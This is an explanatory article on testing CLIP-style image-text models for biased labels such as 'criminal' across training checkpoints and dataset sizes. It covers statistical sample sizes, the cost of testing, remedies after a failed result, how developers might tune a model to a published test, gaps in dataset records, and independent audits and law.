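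Few developers can afford to repeat their largest run. They could repeat a smaller one several times and use the variation between those runs as a rough guide to the uncertainty at the largest size. Even Nezhurina and colleagues, whose study has unusually many runs, trained only one model for each combination of design and length in their main experiments.

### How many faces to test

The number of photographs limits precision in a different way. For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ faces, the 95% margin of error is about

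$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 faces in a group and a measured rate of 14%, the 95% margin of error is 6.8 points, so the true rate could be between about 7% and 21%.

Detecting a change takes many more faces. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, using different faces at the two checkpoints. Each group then needs about

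$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

faces per checkpoint, where 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for those two percentages. For a rise from 14% to 19%, the result is 860, or roughly 900 with the correction that statisticians often add for counts. With 93 faces, the number of Black men in the Chicago portraits, the test could reliably detect only a rise from 14% to about 31%.

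There is no reason to use different faces, though. When both checkpoints label the same photographs, a face that gets the same result from both adds no noise to the comparison. Only the faces that switch matter. If a share $b$ gains the label and a share $c$ loses it, the group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}$$

| What the test should detect | Faces needed per group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 14% to 19%, different faces at each checkpoint | 860 |
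| The same rise, same faces, 12% gain the label and 7% lose it | 600 |
| The same rise, same faces, 7% gain the label and 2% lose it | 280 |
| One group's rate rises by 5 points more than another's, same faces, similar switching in both groups | 560 |

Measuring disparity (the last row) takes about twice as many faces because both groups' changes are uncertain. Al Sahili and colleagues tested about 780 FairFace pictures for each combination of race and gender, which is enough for any of the paired comparisons in the table. The auditors of OpenCLIP also used the same faces for every model, and Birhane and colleagues have put scores for individual faces online, so other researchers could do a paired analysis of the existing audits.

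The simple formula for the margin of error fails for very low rates. ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M labelled none of the 52 Asian men in the Chicago portraits "criminal", so the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which Birhane and colleagues used for hateful captions, gives a more sensible range of 0% to 6.9%. For skew scores, whose margin of error has no simple formula, Al Sahili and colleagues used the bootstrap. It draws a new sample from the test pictures thousands of times, recalculates the score each time and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

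Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With eight groups and five measurements, there are 40 comparisons between any two dataset sizes, and about two of them would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. A developer can name a few main comparisons before training and treat the others as leads to check in another run.

### What the tests cost

Al Sahili and colleagues report that one A100 graphics processor ran their full benchmark of nearly 16,000 pictures in under thirty minutes. At that speed, testing 100 checkpoints would take about 50 processor-hours. One training run at DataComp's largest scale takes about 41,000 processor-hours, so the tests would add roughly 0.1% to its computation.

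Training the extra models is the main expense. Developers who already train models on several dataset sizes to measure accuracy have paid for most of this, except the repeated runs. Outsiders usually cannot afford it. Ganesh and colleagues cite an estimate of about $450,000 for one language model of GPT-3's quality, and several runs would multiply that cost.

Auditing the training data also takes storage and compute. According to Birhane and colleagues, LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes with its images. Without the images, its captions, links and similarity scores take up 321 gigabytes, and those for LAION-400M take up 54 gigabytes. The data for a caption audit therefore fits on an ordinary hard drive, but the auditors still lacked the resources to run a hate classifier over all 2 billion captions, so they used a sample of 12.8 million.

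### What to do after a bad result

If a new checkpoint exceeds a limit, the developer should first check whether it still does so with other templates and a second set of photographs, which takes minutes. If the rate is still too high, the developer can refilter the data, retrain the model, restrict its use or release it with a warning.

Refiltering the data addresses the source of the problem, but it requires a new training run, and filters can remove data about the wrong people. Retraining only the last part of a run takes less compute. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training for four of their models, using the same text but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. All four then made fewer stereotyped choices in a test that links pronouns to occupations, and the largest ended up leaning against the stereotypes. The models became only slightly worse at predicting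 ordinary text.

Developers can easily swap pronouns in text, but replacing a word in a caption doesn't change who is in the photograph, so they would have to change the mix of image-text pairs. Google's balancing experiments with CLIP suggest that a short final round of training on balanced data can correct how often a model favours one gender overall, but that links between gender and occupations fade slowly. Correcting a bad result on crime labels might therefore take much longer retraining.

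Debiasing methods that leave the image encoder unchanged take even less compute, but they can reduce one harm while increasing another. Al Sahili and colleagues tested one such method, SANER, which adds a small trained layer to the text encoder. On ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B-en, it lowered gender skew on crime labels in FairFace from 2.65 to 1.92 and race skew from 4.02 to 2.93. The share of faces given a crime label stayed at about 3%, but the share given an adjective for low agency, meaning little drive or competence, rose from 36% to 85%. Most of the debiased models in the study show a similar jump, so part of it may come from how the researchers ran the test. Either way, a developer has to rerun every harm metric after a fix, not only the one the model failed.

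Restricting use is the quickest option. Birhane and colleagues urge developers to keep such models out of high-stakes settings. A company can block some uses of a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't enforce restrictions once anyone can download the weights.

Developers should also not use a model that failed the harm tests to filter the next dataset. Birhane and colleagues show portraits of four Black people whose similarity to "a photo of a criminal" was below LAION's threshold of 0.28 in the LAION-400M model and above it in the LAION-2B-en model. Only a filter based on the second model would have accepted "criminal" as a caption for these faces. The auditors picked these examples, so the four portraits don't show how common the problem is.

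A bad result for CLIP doesn't show that a captioning system built on it will also do badly, because Ramos and colleagues found no reliable link between the biases of the two.

Whatever the developer decides, publishing the failed result helps the next team. If developers publish only successful runs, readers can't tell whether larger datasets usually increase social harms.

### Tuning a model to the test

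Once a harm score can delay a release, developers have a reason to improve the score instead of the model. For example, a team could delete every training caption containing "criminal" but keep those containing "thug" and "gangster". The score on the published test would improve a lot, but people searching for "thug" would get the same faces as before.

Ganesh and colleagues changed the order of the training examples for a single pass and could widen or narrow the gap between women and men almost at will, with little effect on overall accuracy. This worked even on models trained with debiasing methods. Their classifiers were tiny, but the result means a good score at one checkpoint can depend on which examples came last.

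Choosing the best of several checkpoints has a similar effect. If ten checkpoints have "criminal" rates that vary around 14% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of the ten will be about 9% on average. A developer can reasonably release that checkpoint, because it may really label fewer faces "criminal". But a comparison of dataset sizes would be misleading if one model was the best of ten checkpoints and the other was the last of its run. Reporting the final checkpoint of every run, whichever one the developer releases, avoids this problem.

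A second test set that only an outside body can see would expose most tuning to the public test. Developers would use the public photographs and labels during training, and the outside body would test the finished model on new faces and on synonyms of the public labels. If the public score improved and the hidden one didn't, the developer probably tuned the model to the public test. The hidden photographs would also be less likely to turn up in later training data.

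### Data, names and missing records

Outsiders can test the models OpenAI released, but they can't train another on half of its private dataset to see what changes.

Public datasets shrink as their links die. LAION withdrew LAION-5B over images of child abuse, and the cleaned version is still a list of links to other people's websites. When Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded its English research subset, about 30% of the links were dead, which left 1.4 billion pairs. They lost a similar share of DFN-2B, another public dataset. Nobody can now retrain the audited models on exactly the same data. The missing pairs may not be a random sample, since small personal sites probably disappear faster than large commercial ones. Researchers who want to compare two dataset sizes should draw both from the same download and publish the list of pairs they retrieved.

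Training records can also be poor. The OpenCLIP model at the centre of the audits is named "laion2b_s32b_b82k". Birhane and colleagues couldn't find an explanation of the name in the documentation and eventually got one from a GitHub discussion thread. "s32b" means 32 billion training samples and "b82k" means a batch size of 82,000. The matching model's name, "laion400m_e32", gives the number of passes through the data but not the batch size.

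Even the decoded name is only approximate, because LAION's description of the model lists a batch size that rose from 79,000 to 86,000. A short file with each checkpoint could list the exact dataset version, the filters, the number of samples, the batch size, the learning rate and any restarts. Biderman and colleagues published most of this for every Pythia model.

### Developers' tests and independent audits

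Developers are in the best position to run the protocol because they have the data, the intermediate checkpoints and the computing power, and can stop a run that is going wrong. But they also choose which results to publish and lose money if a model fails. Birhane and colleagues encourage companies to audit themselves but consider this insufficient, and want researchers, regulators and funders to give independent auditors access to computing power. In their 2024 paper, Birhane and colleagues also call for legally enforceable access to training data.

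Independent auditors have less reason to hide a bad result, but they can usually test only finished models, often with small sets of photographs. They also make mistakes. In both audits of OpenCLIP, the claims in the abstract are broader than the tables support. Readers can see this because the auditors published detailed results, which developers of private models rarely do for bias tests.

A developer and an auditor can share the work. The developer could run the public tests on every checkpoint and publish the scores for each photograph, while the auditor repeats a few of those tests and adds hidden ones. For private datasets, the auditor could write the code for a data audit and the developer could run it without handing over the images. The auditor would still need a way to verify that the developer ran it on the real dataset.

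Existing laws require some testing for bias, but not at checkpoints. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training data, including any methods they used to detect bias. The Act doesn't prescribe a harm metric or a comparison between dataset sizes. In the United States, the standards agency NIST asks organisations to evaluate bias and record the results, but its framework is voluntary.

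New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to the protocol in that it specifies a calculation. Each year, employers who use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare how often the tools select people of each sex and race. The law applies to tools that employers already use, so it doesn't require the developer of an image-text model to test a checkpoint before release.
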